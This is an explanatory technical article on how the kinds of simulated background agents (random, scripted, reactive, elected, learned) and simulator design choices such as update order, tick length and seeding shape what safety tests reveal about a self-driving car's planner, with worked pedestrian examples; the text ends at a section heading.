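# Multi-agent simulators for safety testing: how random, scripted, reactive, elected and learned agents shape what a test reveals about a planner

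## What is being tested, and the agents around it

A multi-agent simulator for safety testing is a program that runs decision-making software among other simulated agents, so that engineers can find the software's faults before it is used in the real world. Engineers use these simulators to test aircraft collision-avoidance systems, robots and self-driving cars. In a self-driving car, the software under test is the planner, which uses the positions and speeds of nearby road users, a map and a destination to choose the car's path and speed. The car the planner controls is the ego vehicle, and every other simulated road user, including pedestrians, is a background agent. A test of the planner alone feeds it positions and speeds directly, so faults in the cameras or radar don't affect the results.

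Background agents may act at random, follow a timetable, obey a rule, wait for a coordinator to pick them, or run a policy learned from data. The same planner can look careful or dangerous depending on which kind of agent it is tested against.

### One car, one pedestrian

*An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2019) describes a series of pedestrian experiments in Bristol. The ego vehicle drives along a straight two-lane road at 9 m/s, about 20 mph, and a pedestrian who walks at 1.4 m/s is on the pavement. The simulator advances time in one-second steps, called ticks. The paper puts the car's stopping distance at 12 m, so no planner can avoid hitting a pedestrian by braking if the pedestrian enters the car's path closer than that. The next 9 m, from 12 to 21 m ahead of the car, is called the precondition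 zone, and the car covers it in one tick. The planner must respond to a pedestrian who steps into this zone, and it still has room to do so.

The zone is easy to miss. Suppose the car will pass 1.5 m from the kerb. The pedestrian needs a little over a second to cover that distance, and the car travels nearly 10 m in that time, so the pedestrian has to step out during the one second when the car is between about 22 and 31 m away. The planner has time to spare if the pedestrian steps out before then, and none if the pedestrian steps out after.

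A random pedestrian picks an action at random at every tick, either standing still or moving forward, back, left or right. In many runs the car drives past a pedestrian who is wandering on the pavement, and a run like that without a collision is no evidence that the planner can brake. Over a great many runs, the tester may see a movement that nobody would have thought to script, such as a pedestrian who steps into the road, turns back and steps out again.

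A scripted pedestrian leaves the kerb at a fixed moment, say five seconds into the run. The tester can place that moment inside the window and repeat the identical test after every software change, which is a good way to notice when a change has broken something. But the timing only works if the car arrives on schedule. A planner that approaches at 8 m/s instead of 9 is 5 m further back after five seconds. That is enough to put a step timed for the middle of the window outside it, and the tester then records a pass even though the intended situation never arose.

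A reactive pedestrian moves in response to the car. One possible rule is to cross as soon as the car comes within 30 m. Another is to wait for a gap and retreat if the car keeps coming. Under the second rule, a planner that never yields could complete many runs without a collision, because the pedestrian does all the avoiding. The tester therefore needs to know which rule a reactive agent follows.

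To elect a pedestrian, a coordinator picks one of several candidates on the pavement, for instance the one nearest the car. The coordinator can be part of the simulator or a protocol among the agents. Only the chosen pedestrian crosses, while the others walk on, so the tester can see whether the planner brakes for the person in the road or for everyone near the road. If each pedestrian followed the 30 m rule independently, several might step out together, which is unusual on a real street and makes it harder to tell which of them the planner responded to.

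Finally, a learned pedestrian runs a policy, which is a function that maps the observed situation to an action. Its developers train the policy using recordings of real people, reinforcement learning (rewarded trial and error), or both. The pedestrian might slow at the kerb, wait until the car is clearly giving way and then hurry across. A run like this could show whether the planner copes with ordinary give and take, or whether it stops and never starts again. The pedestrian is likely to step out dangerously only rarely if people rarely did so in the recordings. After a collision, somebody has to check whether the pedestrian moved in a way no person would.

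The planner's input doesn't show which of these pedestrians it is facing. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that a vehicle under test has no access to other road users' intentions and must infer them from motion, context and traffic rules. The type of agent therefore affects the test only through how the agent moves and whether its movements change when the planner's do.

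### Scenes, scenarios and loops

A scene is a snapshot of the road, the objects on it and the state of every agent. A scenario is a sequence of scenes that develops over time from an initial scene. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (Steimle, Menzel and Maurer, 2021) adopts both definitions from earlier work and distinguishes three levels of detail for scenarios. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of a car". A logical scenario gives ranges instead, such as a car speed of 5 to 15 m/s and a crossing that starts between 0 and 10 seconds into the run. A concrete scenario fixes every value, and a simulator needs this level of detail to start a run.

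The author of a scenario can list the actions and events that follow the initial scene, as in a script. Steimle and colleagues also allow the author to give only the initial scene and instruct every actor to pursue its own goals. Reactive and learned agents mostly belong to this second kind of scenario, where the author can't know in advance what the later scenes will contain.

Tests also differ in whether the planner can influence the run. In an open-loop test, the planner receives recorded scenes and proposes a path, but the next scene comes from the recording whatever it proposed. The tester measures how far the proposed path lies from the one the human driver took. A common measure is the average displacement error, (1/T) Σ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖, where ŷₜ is the proposed position at tick t, yₜ is the recorded position and T is the number of ticks. A path that stays half a metre to one side of the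 recorded one has an error of 0.5 m, whether the deviation takes the car towards a pedestrian or away from them.

In a closed loop, the simulator moves the ego vehicle according to the planner's choice and returns the resulting scene. If the planner brakes late, the car is closer to the pedestrian at the next time step. The pedestrian may not respond, though, because a closed-loop test can surround the planner with agents that repeat a recording. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes the nuPlan benchmark, which offers closed-loop tests with either replayed traffic or vehicles that react. Reactive agents make sense only in a closed loop, since in an open loop the planner's choices never affect them.

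### Why simulate, and for what purpose

Americans drive about 100 million miles for each road death. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars driving day and night more than 12 years. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, over many releases of its software. It reports enough of those miles to show fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but too few to support a statistical conclusion about deaths.

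A simulator lets the tester put a pedestrian at the kerb in every run, and nobody gets hurt when the planner fails. How the tester should use that freedom depends on the purpose of the test.

One purpose of testing is to find faults. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives a notation for this. In the pedestrian test, let x be the sequence of the pedestrian's movements, f(x) the history of the whole scene that results when the planner drives through it, and ψ a safety property, such as the car never touching the pedestrian. Falsification means finding any x for which f(x) violates ψ, and one counterexample is enough. Developers care more about failures that could plausibly happen, so some searches look for the violation with the highest p(x), where p is a model of how probable each behaviour is on real roads.

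A different purpose is to estimate how often faults occur. The quantity of interest is now

P(fail) = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}],

the expected share of runs that violate ψ when the movements x follow the probabilities p. A pedestrian who steps out at the worst moment in every run is excellent for finding faults and useless here, unless the tester corrects for it. Importance sampling is the standard correction. If the simulator makes pedestrians step out 1,000 times as often as they do in reality, each collision that follows from such a step counts as a thousandth of a collision. The correction is only as good as p, and p is hard to know for just those behaviours that people rarely show.

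Searching for failures is easily confused with estimating how often they occur. Forty collisions in a hundred runs against a hostile pedestrian prove that the planner has a fault, but they don't imply that it would fail 40% of the time on the street. Many of those collisions may also be the same failure repeated. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods often settle on one failure, for instance the likeliest or the worst, without exploring the other ways in which the system could fail. A search supports calling a planner safe if an adequate exploration finds no failures, while an estimate supports it if the probability of failure is below an acceptable threshold.

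The remaining purpose is to rank planners, as public benchmarks do. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), for example, scores each planner against several kinds of traffic, including aggressive, normal and cautious drivers and a mixture of the three. A ranking doesn't need a correct p, provided that the agents don't favour one planner over another. That condition is hard to meet. Replayed traffic moves identically for every planner, but it suits a planner that drives as the recorded driver did. When traffic is reactive, planners face different movements even though the agents follow the same rules, because each planner provokes different responses.

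### Posing the situation and judging the response

Whatever its purpose, a test needs a situation that demands something of the planner and a way to judge whether the planner dealt with it. Background agents help create the situation. Evaluation criteria are used to judge the response, and might cover contact, the smallest gap, harsh braking or progress along the route. Steimle and colleagues argue that a scenario should contain no evaluation criteria. They define a test case as a scenario plus one or more criteria, so the same scenario of a pedestrian crossing can be used to test collision avoidance or passenger comfort. A planner that stops 20 m short of every pedestrian would do well on the smallest gap but badly on progress.

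Published success rates are easy to misread because they can describe the test agents rather than the planner. Chance and colleagues count a run as successful when a pedestrian enters the precondition zone. The car in their experiments drives at constant speed and never brakes, and they do not assess whether it passes or fails, so a high success rate reflects the pedestrians' behaviour.

To judge a planner, the tester needs to know whether the situation arose and how it ended. If nobody entered the zone, the absence of a collision is uninformative. If somebody did and the car hit them, the planner failed at something it could have done. A car already travelling at 9 m/s needs 12 m to stop, so it cannot stop in time for a pedestrian who steps out 5 m ahead. But a better planner might have slowed down earlier, beside a crowded pavement. Criteria that apply only once the pedestrian reaches the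 road would give it no credit for slowing down.

### The types of agent compared

Other types of agent matter once a simulation includes vehicles as well as pedestrians. Log replay moves an agent along its recorded path whatever the ego vehicle does. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a car-following formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast that gap is closing. A proximity agent starts a set manoeuvre when the ego vehicle comes within a given distance, like the pedestrian with the 30 m rule. Developers train or optimise an adversarial agent to make the planner fail.

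| Agent | What it observes | What decides its action | Does it respond to the planner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | A random draw, at every tick or once for the moment of crossing | No |
| Scripted | The simulation clock | A timetable that the tester wrote | No |
| Log replay | The simulation clock | The recorded path | No |
| Proximity | Its distance from the ego vehicle | A threshold, then a set manoeuvre | Once, at the trigger |
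| Elected | Its own surroundings; the coordinator compares all the candidates | The coordinator's choice, then a set manoeuvre | Once, through that choice |
| IDM vehicle | Its own speed, and the gap and closing speed to the vehicle ahead | A formula | Continuously, but only by changing speed, and only when the ego vehicle is the one ahead |
| Learned | Usually the road layout and the recent motion of nearby agents | A trained policy | Continuously, if the ego vehicle is among its inputs |
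| Adversarial | Anything from nothing to the full scene | A search or a trained policy that aims at failure | Within a run if it is a policy; otherwise only from one run to the next |

Rahmani and colleagues report that the popular simulators SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically control the other vehicles with simple rules or replayed recordings. Research benchmarks have begun to add learned traffic. *Driving is a Game* (2025), for instance, tests a planner in traffic controlled by log replay, by IDM or by a learned model named SMART. SMART works somewhat like a language model. It divides motion into short standard pieces and predicts each agent's next piece from its earlier ones, the motion of the other agents and the road.

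The categories overlap. The usual definition of a reactive agent is any agent whose actions depend on what the ego vehicle or other agents do, which includes everything from the proximity agent to the learned one. But some of these agents respond much more than others. If the planner brakes halfway through the encounter, a proximity pedestrian with a fixed crossing keeps walking at the same pace, an IDM car behind the ego vehicle slows down in its lane, and a learned driver might slow down, change lanes or do something its training never covered.

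## How one simulation loop runs different kinds of agent

A simulator can run a random pedestrian, a replayed car and a learned driver side by side because it treats them all the same way. At every tick, it gives each agent an observation, collects an action and moves the world forward. The planner is another agent in this loop. The pseudocode below is one way to write the loop.

```
run(scenario, seed, max_ticks):
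    world = reset(scenario, seed)
    for agent in world.agents:               # the planner is one of them
        agent.reset(own_seed(seed, agent.name))

    for tick in 1 to max_ticks:
        old = copy(world)
        actions = {}
        for agent in world.agents:
            observation = observe(old, agent)
            actions[agent] = agent.act(observation)

        moves = resolve_conflicts(old, actions)
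        world = advance(old, moves, dt)
        log(tick, world, actions)

        if check_assertions(old, world) finds a violation:
            return "violation", log
        if the ego vehicle has reached its destination:
            return "arrived", log

    return "out of time", log
```

The seed is the number that initializes the random number generators, and dt is the length of a tick. If two agents pick the same grid cell, resolve_conflicts determines which one gets it. A simulator with realistic physics may instead let both move and compute the crash. An assertion is a condition that must hold throughout the run, for instance that the ego vehicle never touches a pedestrian.

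In *Multi-Agent Connected Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Palanisamy describes the same loop as a game. At each tick, agent i receives its part oᵢ of a joint observation and picks an action aᵢ. The next state s′ and joint observation o then occur with probability P(s′, o | s, a), where s is the current state and a = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ contains the actions of all n agents. The planner chooses only one component of a. Palanisamy's platform, MACAD-Gym, runs such games in the CARLA simulator. In one of them, learned agents control two cars, a pedestrian and a motorcyclist at a junction with traffic lights.

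The formula assumes that s holds everything the next state depends on. To restart a run from the middle, a tester therefore needs to save positions and speeds, anything stored in the agents' memory, such as a pedestrian's decision to cross, and the current state of each random number generator.

### Where each agent plugs in

Each kind of agent needs only its own version of act:

```
random:      act(obs) = own_generator.choose(stay, forward, back, left, right)
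replayed:    act(obs) = move_to(recording[obs.time + dt])
rule-based:  act(obs) = accelerate(idm(obs.speed, obs.gap, obs.closing_speed))
neural:      act(obs) = policy(obs.map, obs.recent_motion)
```

These four lines return different types of action, and the simulator has to accept all of them. *SMARTS* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2020) describes a driving simulator in which an agent can set the throttle, brake and steering, supply a path to track, or simply follow a lane. The type of action matters for replayed cars. If the simulator places a car directly at each recorded position, the car repeats the recording exactly but may pass through obstacles. If a physics engine steers the car along the recorded path instead, a collision can knock it off course, and it may drift a little from the recording even without a collision.

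Agents can also differ in what they observe. Zhou and colleagues let a background agent either use the same observations as the driving software under test or read the simulator's state directly, which saves computation. But a pedestrian that reads the car's exact speed can judge gaps better than any person, so a planner that relies on pedestrians to keep out of its way will look safer than it is.

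Rahmani and colleagues distinguish decentralised traffic, where each agent has its own policy, from centralised traffic, where one learned model produces the next states of all the agents. The loop can call a centralised model once to get actions for many agents. If the model also predicts the ego vehicle's movement, the simulator has to discard that prediction and use the planner's action. A coordinator that elects agents can run just before the loop collects actions and add its choice to the observations.

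### Acting at once or in turn

The pseudocode copies the world before anybody acts, so all the agents respond to the same old state. A loop can also let them take turns:

```
for agent in world.agents:
    observation = observe(world, agent)
    world = apply(world, agent, agent.act(observation))
```

PettingZoo, a Python library of environments for multi-agent reinforcement learning, offers two APIs. In the *Parallel API*, the user's program passes the environment a dictionary of every agent's actions and gets back every agent's observations. In the *AEC* ("agent environment cycle") *API*, agents act one at a time, and each receives an updated observation before its turn.

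In *PettingZoo*, Terry, Black and colleagues (2020) argue that agents should take turns by default, mainly because game code nearly always updates agents one at a time, even when the interface presents their actions as simultaneous. Suppose Alice and Bob both try to step into the same square, and Alice gets it because she comes first in the program's list, though nobody meant the list's order to be part of the game. By the time the program carries out Bob's step, the observation he based it on is out of date.

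Such a bug can go unnoticed for years, as one did in a popular implementation of a game called Cleanup. Agents in the game fire beams to clean a polluted river, and a beam stops at the first dirty tile it hits. If agent 1 fires first and cleans the near tile, agent 2's beam can travel on and clean the far one. Terry and colleagues show that when the two agents swap labels but keep their positions and actions, the far tile stays dirty. In a driving test, the ego vehicle and another car might go for the same gap in traffic on the same tick. If the simulator always processes the ego vehicle first, the planner wins every such gap, and the tester credits it with merging well.

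When agents take turns, the order still matters, but it is visible, and each agent learns what the others have just done. Terry and colleagues prove that turn-based and simultaneous games can each represent the other, so their argument is about which mistakes programmers are likely to make. They also accept that this kind of bug can't arise in the physical world, where time is continuous, or in a simulation with enough delay between observing and acting. Switching to a turn-based interface may not help, because agents may still be working from old observations. An earlier version of PettingZoo's *Parallel API* describes how to convert a simultaneous environment by splitting each round into turns, but the agents still see only observations from the previous round.

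The effect on a safety test can be large. Suppose a car on a grid moves 6 cells per tick and needs 8 cells to stop. A pedestrian stands 15 cells ahead and 1 cell to the side of the car's path, and steps into the path once the car is within 15 cells, counting cells along the road plus cells across it. If each cell is 1.5 m long and each tick lasts a second, the car's speed and stopping distance match those in the Bristol experiments.

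If the car moves first, it advances 6 cells. The pedestrian then sees a distance of 9 + 1 = 10 and steps out 9 cells ahead of the car. The planner sees the pedestrian on its next turn and can stop with a cell to spare.

If the car and the pedestrian both act on the old state, the pedestrian sees a distance of 15 + 1 = 16 and waits while the car advances 6 cells. On the next tick, the pedestrian sees a distance of 10 and steps out as the car advances another 6 cells. The pedestrian is now in the road 3 cells ahead of the car, and a collision is unavoidable.

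The planner, the pedestrian's rule and the starting positions are the same in both cases. With cells of 1.5 m, the pedestrian steps out 13.5 m ahead in one case, inside the precondition zone, and 4.5 m ahead in the other, which is too close. A tester who didn't know the update order might blame the planner for the collision.

The cause is the pedestrian's outdated information more than the order in which the agents move. If the agents take turns and the pedestrian goes first, the pedestrian waits once, sees a distance of 10 on the second tick and steps out 9 cells ahead of the car before it moves again. The planner faces the same encounter, on the same tick, as when the car goes first. When both act on the old state, the car ends each step 6 cells nearer than the distance the pedestrian acted on, so a 15-cell trigger works like a 9-cell one. The tester could restore the original encounter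 by raising the trigger to 21 cells, or reduce the error by using shorter ticks. At 9 m/s, a tick of 0.1 s reduces the error from 9 m to 0.9 m.

Long ticks also make it harder to detect the collision. With a pedestrian 3 cells ahead, even a braking car covers more than 3 cells in the next tick and may end up past the pedestrian. A program that compares only the positions at the end of each tick then misses the collision. In the pseudocode, check_assertions therefore receives both the old and new states so that it can examine the path between them.

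The timing of the check within the loop can also matter. In a game called pursuit, eight pursuers try to surround 30 evaders that move at random. The original program moved the pursuers, then the evaders, and then checked for captures, so an evader could slip away after the pursuers had surrounded it. Terry and colleagues removed this randomness by swapping two lines of code. Pursuers trained on the changed game earned 22% more reward on average with one learning algorithm and 16% more with another.

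### Agents on different clocks

Agents needn't all make decisions at the same rate. Palanisamy calls an environment synchronous if every agent must act at each step, and asynchronous if different agents can act at different frequencies. A loop with a fixed tick can handle slower agents by letting them make a plan and carry it out over several ticks:

```
if tick is a multiple of agent.period:
    agent.plan = agent.decide(observation)
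actions[agent] = agent.plan.next_step()
```

*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) puts SMART, a learned traffic model that predicts motion in short standard pieces, into the nuPlan simulator. nuPlan runs at ten ticks a second, but SMART makes only two decisions a second. Every half-second, the simulator gives SMART the current scene and the last second of movement, and SMART predicts the next piece of motion for each agent. The program then fills in the intermediate positions, and the agents follow them for the next five ticks. A 15-second run of 150 ticks therefore uses 30 SMART decisions.

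SMART can predict eight seconds ahead, so the simulator could have run it far less often. Hagedorn and colleagues chose the shorter interval to keep the feedback between the planner and the traffic tight, but some lag remains. The surrounding cars can respond almost at once if the planner brakes just before a SMART decision, but if it brakes on the tick after one, they continue their old motion for about another 0.4 s. Human drivers also take time to react, but their delay doesn't depend on where the simulator is in a half-second cycle. A car moving at 9 m/s travels 3.6 m in 0.4 s, which is enough to decide a close merge. A tester can check whether the lag affected the result by repeating the run with SMART's decisions shifted by a tick or two.

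The physics may need shorter time steps than any of the agents. According to an older version of CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*, CARLA splits each tick into at most six physics steps of 1/60 s, so a tick should not exceed the 0.1 s that six steps can cover. The one-second tick of the Bristol experiments works for pedestrians on a grid but would be far too long for CARLA's physics.

### Handing an agent to another controller

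Running a neural network for every car in a simulated city takes a lot of computation, and most of those cars never come near the ego vehicle. Zhou and colleagues therefore built SMARTS so that a vehicle can change controllers during a run. A traffic program that needs little computation moves most of the vehicles, and more elaborate agents take over inside a region called a bubble. The tester can fix a bubble to a place, such as a difficult junction, or attach it to a moving vehicle.

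SMARTS's *Bubbles* describes how an agent takes over a vehicle from the traffic program. A vehicle approaching a bubble first enters a surrounding strip called the airlock, where the agent starts to receive observations from the vehicle but the traffic program still drives it. The agent takes control when the vehicle enters the bubble, and gives it up once the vehicle has left both the bubble and the airlock. The simulator may also have to replace the vehicle's body, because the traffic program typically treats each vehicle as a rectangle without wheels or steering.

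The airlock gives an agent time to collect the history it needs. If a policy uses the last second of movement, as SMART does in nuPlan, a car at 10 m/s needs an airlock at least 10 m deep. With a shallower one, the agent would make its first decisions from an incomplete history, probably just as the car reaches the junction the bubble is meant to test.

Replayed cars are harder to handle because they generally can't return to their recording. Suppose an agent takes over a recorded car at 10 m/s and lets the ego vehicle merge, which delays the car by two seconds. The car is now 20 m behind its recorded position and would have to jump that distance in a single tick to rejoin the recording. SMARTS avoids the jump by giving control of the car to a simple traffic program, which tries to drive it to its original destination without hitting anything.

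One car may have had three different controllers by the end of such a run. If the log names the controller at every tick, the tester can see which one was driving when something went wrong. The tester can also see when a car that appeared to ignore the ego vehicle was only replaying a recording because it was still outside the bubble.

### When to stop, and what to count

The pseudocode stops at the first violation, on arrival or when time runs out. It returns which of these happened, because a run without a collision isn't necessarily a success. Zhou and colleagues trained groups of cars to cross an unprotected intersection. With no background traffic, the cars trained by PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, had a collision rate of 10% but a completion rate of only 7%. CommNet, a method in which agents share information, had a collision rate of 30% and a completion rate of 70%.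 Zhou and colleagues note that the collision and completion rates needn't add up to 100%, because an agent may fail to reach its destination before the episode ends.

Stopping runs early also reduces the amount of driving in the results. Suppose a tester plans 100 runs of one minute each, and 30 of them end in a collision after 20 seconds. The planner has driven for 80 minutes, so its collision rate is 0.375 a minute. Dividing by the planned 100 minutes would give 0.3. Neither figure includes faults that would have appeared later in the 30 shortened runs. If a planner brakes too late and hits a pedestrian at 20 seconds, the test won't show that it would have run a red light at 40 seconds until someone fixes the braking.

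Letting the run continue after a collision also creates problems. If the ego vehicle overlaps a pedestrian for three ticks, a poorly written program counts three collisions. A crash between two background cars is harder to classify. The planner may have caused it by forcing one of them to swerve. If the planner had nothing to do with it, the tester should probably leave the run out of the collision rate.

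### What a seed does and doesn't fix

A seed fixes the sequence of numbers that a random number generator produces. The traffic simulator SUMO uses the seed 23423 unless the user changes it (SUMO, *Randomness*), so its runs are repeatable by default.

When agents share a random number generator, the seed fixes the sequence of numbers but not which agent gets each one. Suppose a new version of the planner drives more slowly, so that one pedestrian stays in the scene a few ticks longer. That pedestrian takes numbers that would have gone to others, and from then on all the pedestrians move differently. Because the seeds were equal, the tester wrongly believes that both versions drove through the same traffic. The pseudocode avoids this by giving each agent its own seed. SUMO similarly uses several generators to keep different aspects of the simulation from affecting each other.

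Even a simulation with no random choices may give different results when repeated. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) tested this in CARLA 0.9.6, which is built on the Unreal game engine. They sent cars and pedestrians along fixed waypoints at a T-junction, in ticks of 0.05 s, and ran each of six tests 1,000 times. They also ran other programs on the same computer to raise its processor load in stages up to 95%.

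They calculated σₐ(t), the standard deviation of road user a's position at moment t across the repeated runs. The result for a test is the largest σₐ(t) for any road user at any moment. They set a tolerance of 1 cm, since an error of a metre would make it impossible to tell a collision from a near miss.

| Test | Largest deviation, all results | Largest deviation, before any collision and at no more than 75% load |
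|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Collisions made repeated runs differ the most. When a car hit the pedestrian, the car's path immediately began to vary from run to run, and the path of a second car, not involved in the collision, began to vary about five seconds later. Chance and colleagues advise testers to consider ending a run at the first collision and to keep the load at 75% or less. CARLA, at least in that version, was therefore unsuitable for studying what a planner does after a crash.

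The chosen measure, standard deviation, may miss rare but large differences between runs. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three deviated by more than 10 cm. If three runs in 1,000 are 10 cm off and the rest are identical, the standard deviation is about 0.55 cm, which is within the tolerance. For debugging, it would be safer to also check the largest distance between any two runs. The trial also shows why so many repeats are necessary, because at that rate a tester who does only 100 runs has a 74% chance of seeing none of these deviations.

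Chance and colleagues point out that rounding errors alone don't explain why runs differ, because a program makes the same errors every time if it performs the same operations in the same order. That order can change when several processor cores share the work. The researchers suspect that the operating system's scheduling of tasks was a major cause of the variation. Giving the simulator a higher priority made the runs more alike at 75% load, though some of the extra variation remained. A tester who wants repeatable runs therefore needs to fix the tick length, the map that pedestrians use to find their way, the engine settings, the software versions and the hardware, as well as the seeds.

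Simulators have since added options for repeatable runs. In version 0.9.11, CARLA (2020) added a seeded mode to its Traffic Manager, the component that drives background cars. In this mode, the Traffic Manager should give exactly the same output in every run under the same conditions. This works only in synchronous mode, where the simulator waits for a signal from the tester's program before each tick. According to the older documentation, the simulator ran as fast as possible by default, without waiting. The example program in CARLA's *Traffic manager*, a more recent tutorial, switches on synchronous mode, fixes the tick at 0.05 s and sets a seed.

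These settings control random choices and timing between programs. The cars in the T-junction tests made no random choices, and the tests already used synchronous mode and a fixed tick, so the seeded mode gives no reason to think that the effects of collisions and heavy load have gone away. With *Deterministic Mode*, BeamNG's developer goes further, claiming that the simulator's physics become deterministic once the time between physics steps is constant and independent of rendering. A tester can check this by repeating a run many times on the computer that will run the tests.

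Testers can make learned agents repeatable by removing their randomness. Hagedorn and colleagues do this by always choosing SMART's most probable motion, but this also removes unlikely behaviour. If SMART assigns a 5% probability to a car pulling out in front of the ego vehicle and a higher probability to its waiting, the car waits in every run. Drawing at random with a fixed seed would in principle be just as repeatable, and the tester could change the seed to see the car pull out.

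The planner can introduce variation too. Chance and colleagues tested without an ego vehicle and recommend treating its software as a separate source of variation. For example, a planner that searches for the best path until a time limit expires may find a different path when the computer is busy. Reactive agents can then magnify a small difference. Suppose a pedestrian steps out when the car is within 15 m, the car is travelling at 9 m/s, and the simulation tick is 0.05 s. A 1 cm difference in the car's position can decide whether the pedestrian moves on this tick or the next, when the car is 45 cm closer.

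## Random agents, fixed scripts and replayed recordings

Random pedestrians, replayed pedestrians and those scripted to start at a fixed time don't observe the ego vehicle, so its position can't change when they step out. They differ mainly in where their paths come from, which may be a random number generator, a recording or an author. A fixed seed determines even a random pedestrian's whole path before the car moves. A tester can therefore test two versions of a planner in exactly the same traffic, but the traffic won't adapt if one of them does something nobody foresaw. A script can also make a pedestrian wait until the ego vehicle comes close, but once the pedestrian sets off, it ignores what the planner does.

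### Random agents

Chance and colleagues tested a random pedestrian, which picks one of five actions at every tick, and a constrained random one, which walks along the pavement and randomises only when it crosses.

An unconstrained random pedestrian's steps tend to cancel out. The car in the Bristol experiments travels the length of the road in 11 ticks. If all five actions are equally likely, a pedestrian's movement across the road in that time has a standard deviation of √(11 × 2/5) ≈ 2.1 cells, or about 3 m, which is the width of the pavement. Many pedestrians therefore never reach the car's path. A constrained random pedestrian walks straight across once it sets off, so only its timing can be wrong.

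The simplest way to get more intrusions is to add pedestrians. Suppose each one has a probability p of making some rare intrusion during a run. If the pedestrians are independent, the probability that none of them does so is (1 − p)ⁿ, and therefore

P(at least one intrusion) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.02, the chance is 2% with one pedestrian, 18% with 10, 33% with 20 and 64% with 50. Reaching 95% takes 149 pedestrians in a single run, but 15 runs with 10 pedestrians each are also enough.

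Putting the pedestrians into fewer runs saves computation but makes the results harder to interpret. With 20 pedestrians per run, two or more intrude in 6% of runs, so nearly one in five of the runs with an intrusion has more than one. The formula also fails if the pedestrians block each other's way, or if the planner slows down beside a crowd and so changes the timing for all of them. Intrusions aren't always rare. Three random pedestrians in Bristol triggered the test in 43% of runs, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.17.

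Random agents are most useful for finding unmistakable faults. Suppose a planner estimates when a pedestrian will arrive by dividing the distance by the walking speed. If the pedestrian stops, the planner divides by zero and may crash. A pedestrian who reverses direction at every time step might make the planner keep switching between braking and accelerating. Developers need to fix a planner that crashes or returns a path with an infinite speed, however strangely the pedestrian behaved. But if it only brakes too late for someone zigzagging across the road, they have to decide whether the case is worth their time.

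According to Chance and colleagues, testers usually use random methods early on to quickly build up coverage, the share of a defined set of situations that the tests have exercised. Many random tests are invalid, and even the valid ones often don't exercise the logic that the tester cares about. More runs are wasted as intrusions get rarer. At p = 0.001, 20 pedestrians produce an intrusion in only 2% of runs, and in the other 98% the car drives past people who stay on the pavement.

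### Scripts and scenario languages

A script specifies the behaviour that a random agent would choose by chance. Authors often write scripts in a scenario language, such as the widely used standard ASAM OpenSCENARIO, so that different simulators can run the same test. A file in the standard's XML version places the road users and then lists events, and several events in a row make up a manoeuvre. Each event combines an action, such as walking to the opposite kerb, with a trigger that starts it. The trigger can be a time on the simulation clock or a condition on the road users, such as the distance between them. A pedestrian triggered by its distance from the ego vehicle is a proximity agent.

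The author can also make a value such as the car's speed a parameter, and then change it without rewriting the rest of the script. In Scenic, a programming language from the University of California, Berkeley, the author can replace a number with a probability distribution. Scenic then draws concrete scenarios and discards those that break the author's requirements. A scripted pedestrian whose crossing time comes from such a distribution is a constrained random pedestrian, so scripts and random agents differ mainly in how much the author specifies.

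### A Euro NCAP pedestrian test

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars for European buyers, runs scripted track tests with dummies. In one test, Car-to-Pedestrian Nearside Adult (CPNA), an adult dummy walks into the car's path from the nearer side of the road. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) specifies where the car would hit the dummy if it didn't brake, as a percentage of the car's width from its nearside edge. In CPNA-25, that point is 25% of the way across. WISE Lab's *EURO NCAP Crash Avoidance Scenarios* provides CPNA and other Euro NCAP tests as scripts for GeoScenario, another scenario language.

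The dummy normally walks at 5 km/h. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes a variation at 8 km/h, in which the dummy starts 4.0 m from the point where it would meet the middle of the car and accelerates over the first 1.5 m. For a car 1.8 m wide travelling at 40 km/h, a script could look like this:

```
parameters:
    car_speed        = 40 km/h
    pedestrian_speed = 8 km/h
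    impact_location  = 25%

start:
    the car drives straight ahead at car_speed
    the pedestrian stands 4.0 m from the car's centreline

when the car is 2.27 s from the impact point:
    the pedestrian accelerates to pedestrian_speed over 1.5 m
    and walks on in a straight line
```

The impact point is 0.45 m short of the centreline, so the dummy has to walk 3.55 m. If it accelerates steadily over the first 1.5 m, that stretch takes 1.35 s and the remaining 2.05 m take 0.92 s, which add up to the 2.27 s. The car is about 25 m away when the dummy sets off.

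If the car can brake at 8 m/s², it needs 7.7 m to stop and has to start braking at least 0.69 s before the impact. At that moment the dummy is still 1.1 m outside the car's path. It enters the path only 0.2 s before the impact, so a car that waited until then to brake could not stop in time. The test therefore checks whether the car predicts that the pedestrian will keep walking.

A script like this suits regression tests, which testers repeat after every software change. It also suits regulation, because the manufacturer knows in advance what the car has to do, two laboratories should get the same result, and anyone who disputes a failure can repeat the test. With a random pedestrian, one manufacturer might fail because of an unlucky draw that its competitors never faced.

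### Tuning a planner to the script

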